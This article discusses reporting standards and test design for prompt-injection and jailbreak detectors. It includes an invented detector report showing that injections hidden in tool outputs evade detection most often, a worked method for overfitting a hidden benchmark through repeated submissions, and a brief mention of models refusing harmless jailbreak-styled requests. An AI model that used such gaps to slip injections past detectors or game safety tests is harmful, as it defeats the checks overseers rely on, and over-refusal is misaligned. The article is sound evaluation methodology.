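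The STARD-AI item on thresholds would suit detectors well. It would have required Neves and colleagues to label GuardNet's best threshold as exploratory. STARD-AI also calls for a table of the test's results against the true condition, which gives the four counts needed for a meta-analysis, and a statement of whether the authors have stored the outputs for others to audit.

The Evaluation Cards checklist comes closest to covering hidden attempts, with the question "Was the evaluation run on any previous model versions and not reported?" The website has no field for this, because Reuel and colleagues limited it to information likely to appear in published documents. They argue that people rarely fill in long new forms. The website leaves pilot runs and plans to other records, such as preregistrations, and has a field for a link to one.

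*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) presents a "model info sheet" with 21 questions that require researchers to argue why leakage does not affect their model. The questions follow a list of eight types of leakage, which includes using test data to choose a model's input features but not picking the best of several finished models by test score. Kapoor and Narayanan later led the work on REFORMS, a broader checklist for science that uses machine learning.

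### Do researchers follow the standards?

Many medical researchers don't report their prediction models adequately, even with a guideline to follow. The first version of that guideline, TRIPOD, came out in 2015, but six years later *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods* concluded that reporting in cancer research still needed to improve.

Authors can also submit a checklist with gaps. In one case, a study's copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has blank rows for registration, protocol, funding, code and stored outputs. Readers can't tell from a blank protocol row whether the study had no protocol or the authors skipped the question. TRIPOD+AI is better on this point because authors are supposed to say so if they did not prepare a protocol.

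*Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) offers some evidence that guidelines can make reports more complete, especially when researchers know about them. But a paper can describe its best model completely and still omit the other models tested. None of these sources shows that a checklist leads teams to publish results they would otherwise have left out.

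Reuel and colleagues' website held 101,955 test results for AI models in general in June 2026. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outsider had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the developers' reports gave none of these settings and the outsiders' reports gave 17% of them on average.

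The website's median benchmark had only 10.7% of the desired documentation, or about three of 28 fields, mostly because the website lacks descriptions for many benchmarks. Most of the fields come from automatically written descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the rest 11%. Benchmarks without a description on the website may be well documented elsewhere. The 0.0% completion rate for the preregistration link field is also ambiguous, since it could mean that nobody had registered a plan or that nobody had entered the link.

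### A minimum report for a detector

A detector paper could fit the missing information on about a page. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a candidate, since a team may start hundreds of training runs and abandon most of them within minutes. A workable rule is to count every version if anyone on the team saw its score on the test prompts. Versions compared only on other data can't have inflated the test score by luck, so a one-line summary of them is enough.

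Here is an invented example for a prompt-injection detector:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Four designs, five seeds each; all 20 detectors tested |
| Uses of the test set | One run per detector |
| Rule for choosing | The design with the highest average recall on separate validation prompts; seed 0 for release |
| Threshold | For each detector, the score that flags 1% of 5,000 other harmless prompts |
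| Hostile test prompts | 312 caught, 88 missed: recall 78.0% (95% interval 73.7% to 81.8%) |
| Harmless test prompts | 26 flagged, 1,974 passed: false-positive rate 1.3% (0.9% to 1.9%) |
| Departures from the plan | Removed 11 duplicate prompts before the test |
| Prompt-level results | A file with 2,400 rows, one per prompt, and the scores of all 20 detectors |
| Funding | Who paid, and what say they had in the design and publication |

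The false-positive rate was 1.3% instead of the intended 1%. The team should report the 1.3% and leave the threshold alone, because changing it now would tune it on the test prompts.

The report also needs the results of the losing designs.

| Design | Average recall, validation prompts | Average recall, test prompts | Lowest and highest seed, test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 73% | 69%, 77% |
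| B (chosen) | 81% | 78% | 71%, 84% |
| C | 79% | 80% | 78%, 82% |
| D | 70% | 68% | 61%, 74% |

Design C did better than B on the test, and its results varied less between seeds. The team still reports B as its main result because that was the rule, but readers can see the reasons to prefer C. If the team had published only its highest score, readers would have seen a recall of 84% instead of 78%.

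Finally, the report breaks down the released detector's recall by where the attacker hid the instructions:

| Attack type | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 138 of 150 | 92% |
| Emails | 102 of 120 | 85% |
| Code comments | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Tool outputs | 12 of 50 | 24% |

The overall recall of 78% depends on this mix of attacks. With equal numbers of each type, it would be 69%. Someone who mainly wants to protect an agent's tool calls would probably look for another detector.

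The prompt-level file takes almost no work to produce, since the team already has the scores. Because it contains scores as well as verdicts, readers can use it to calculate recall at a stricter threshold. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the team can replace each one with a number and its attack type, and readers can still do that calculation.

A dishonest team could leave candidates out of this report without anyone knowing, which is one reason to have someone else run the test.

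### Why developers can overfit a hidden test

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in prediction competitions, an impartial third party holds the test data and no entrant sees it before the end. Most researchers, by contrast, can see all their data while they build their models. Every paper Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed that claimed complex models were much better than simple ones at predicting civil war failed to reproduce because of leakage. When they corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage largely disappeared.

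Hiding the prompts stops a team from training on them directly. But each test score reveals a little information about them, and a team that submits often enough can combine that information.

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 prompts, half of them hostile, and returns only a detector's accuracy. A team submits detectors that follow a meaningless rule, such as flagging a prompt when a number computed from its text is odd. Each detector has a true accuracy of 50%, but by luck some score 51% or 52% and others 48% or 49%. The team reverses every detector that scored below 50%, then lets all of them vote on each prompt. Each one now agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With k submissions and n prompts, the vote's expected accuracy on the hidden test is about

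Φ(0.8 × √(k/n))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Submissions | Best single score | Score of the combined vote | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 20 | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% | 50% |

After 400 submissions, and without seeing a single prompt, the team has a useless detector that seems to work fairly well. The usual correction for picking the best of 400 would be far too small, because the team used the earlier scores to build its final detector. An honest team can do something similar by accident if it keeps changes that raise the hidden score and drops those that lower it.

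Limiting submissions is the simplest defence. In this example, five attempts gain only 2 points, although a team could get around the limit by opening more accounts. The organizers can also return less precise scores. If they rounded to the nearest 5 points, nearly nine in ten of these meaningless detectors would be reported as scoring 50%, so the team would learn almost nothing from them. The strongest protection is a second hidden set that the organizers use only once, for the final score.

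Developers also need prompts to practise on. AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided into a public practice set and a private official set. Developers can tune on the practice set as much as they like without learning about the official prompts.

When a detector runs only on its developer's servers, testers have to send their private prompts to the developer, which could store them and train on them. Testers can guard against this by running the detector on their own computers, getting a contract that forbids storage, or using new prompts each time.

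### The MLCommons protocol

Outside tests can disagree widely when each tester chooses its own settings. Three organizations reported scores between 84.7% and 98.9% for GPT-5 on the same mathematics benchmark, according to Reuel and colleagues. A common protocol would make such scores easier to compare.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) is the most developed example for jailbreaks. It covers eight open-weight language models and 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. The testers give each model the plain prompts, then versions disguised with jailbreak techniques, and measure how much the share of safe answers falls. They disclose that they implemented twelve jailbreaks but left one out of the results because their automatic judge could not handle it properly.

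MLCommons' policy helps protect the benchmark against publication bias. The developer of an open-weight model can decline publication only if the model's licence or terms of use prohibit benchmarking, and none did. Developers therefore could not withdraw these models because of bad scores.

The benchmark would need changes before it could rank detectors. It tests whole systems, which can include guardrails, and it measures only unsafe answers. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless. A detector could likewise get a perfect score by flagging everything. A version for detectors should include harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, as the *BELLS-O* comparison did.

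### Who pays for the test?

Outside testers need money, and the companies with the most interest in guardrail tests are those that make guardrails. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, made *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* "in partnership with NVIDIA" and included several of Nvidia's own guardrails in the test. It says it conducted the analysis independently, but it doesn't explain what Nvidia contributed or whether Nvidia paid.

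Artificial Analysis was unusually open about its methods. It ran every guardrail on the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets and published the instructions it gave each guardrail, so readers can repeat most of the comparison. The drawback of using public datasets is that any developer could have trained on them.

Any influence a partner had would be hard to detect by repeating the test, because it would lie in earlier choices, such as which three datasets, guardrails and main metric to use. The average gives a dataset of 450 prompts the same weight as one of 5,083. Nvidia also has several models in the comparison, some tested in more than one mode, which gives it more chances of a lucky high score than a company with one entry.

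The instructions given to each guardrail could also have affected the results. Nvidia's guardrails ran with their own templates or with Nvidia's published ones. For guardrails that expect the user to supply a policy, including those from Google, IBM and OpenAI, Artificial Analysis wrote the policy. It acknowledges that its policy for Google's ShieldGemma was broader than the four categories Google advertises, which made the task "broader, not easier". Each of these choices has a reasonable explanation, and nothing in the article suggests that Nvidia asked for any of them, but a reader can't rule it out.

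Under both medical standards, authors should state who funded a study and what role the funders had. For a guardrail test, this should include whether the sponsor helped choose the datasets or competitors, saw results early, or could have stopped publication. It would be even better if the tester published its list of guardrails, datasets and metrics before running any tests, and if several competing companies shared the cost.

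Shared funding doesn't completely remove the problem. Employees of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Qualcomm helped write the MLCommons benchmark, and the outside reviews of its attacks so far include one by a member organization. Competitors can monitor each other, but they may also share an interest in a test that makes the whole industry look good.

In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so readers can rarely compare two testers' results. For safety benchmarks, that party was usually someone other than the developer, and only 0.8% of the pairs had results from the developer alone.

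### How much should a study keep secret?

A full report could help attackers. In the invented example, the 88 hostile prompts that the detector missed are a list of attacks that work, and the breakdown by type shows that tool outputs are the best place to hide them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* keeps its exact prompts, templates and code secret for this reason, and so that developers can't train on them.

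MLCommons based its decisions on the worst realistic harm from each kind of information. It also withheld each model's results for particular kinds of harm, partly because it couldn't yet give reliable margins of error. Secrecy can also keep useful information from defenders. Child-safety experts had advised that results on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organizations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish them in future versions.

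Keeping a benchmark secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. MLCommons reports that its automatic judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe, but outsiders can't read the answers to see which ones were mislabelled. Tehabsim and colleagues found labelling problems by reading public benchmarks, which they could not have done with hidden ones.

How much to keep secret depends partly on whether attackers can get the detector. If anyone can download it, attackers can find its weak points themselves, so withholding its results by attack type protects little. If it runs only inside a company, the text of successful attacks should go first to the people who can fix the problem and to auditors. The company can publish a hash of the prompt file at the same time.

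Publishing most of the minimum report carries little of this risk. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a team tried 20 detectors, that the rejected designs averaged between 68% and 80% recall, or that the released detector came from seed 0. Security concerns can justify withholding the prompts, but they are a poor reason to withhold the number of candidates or their scores.
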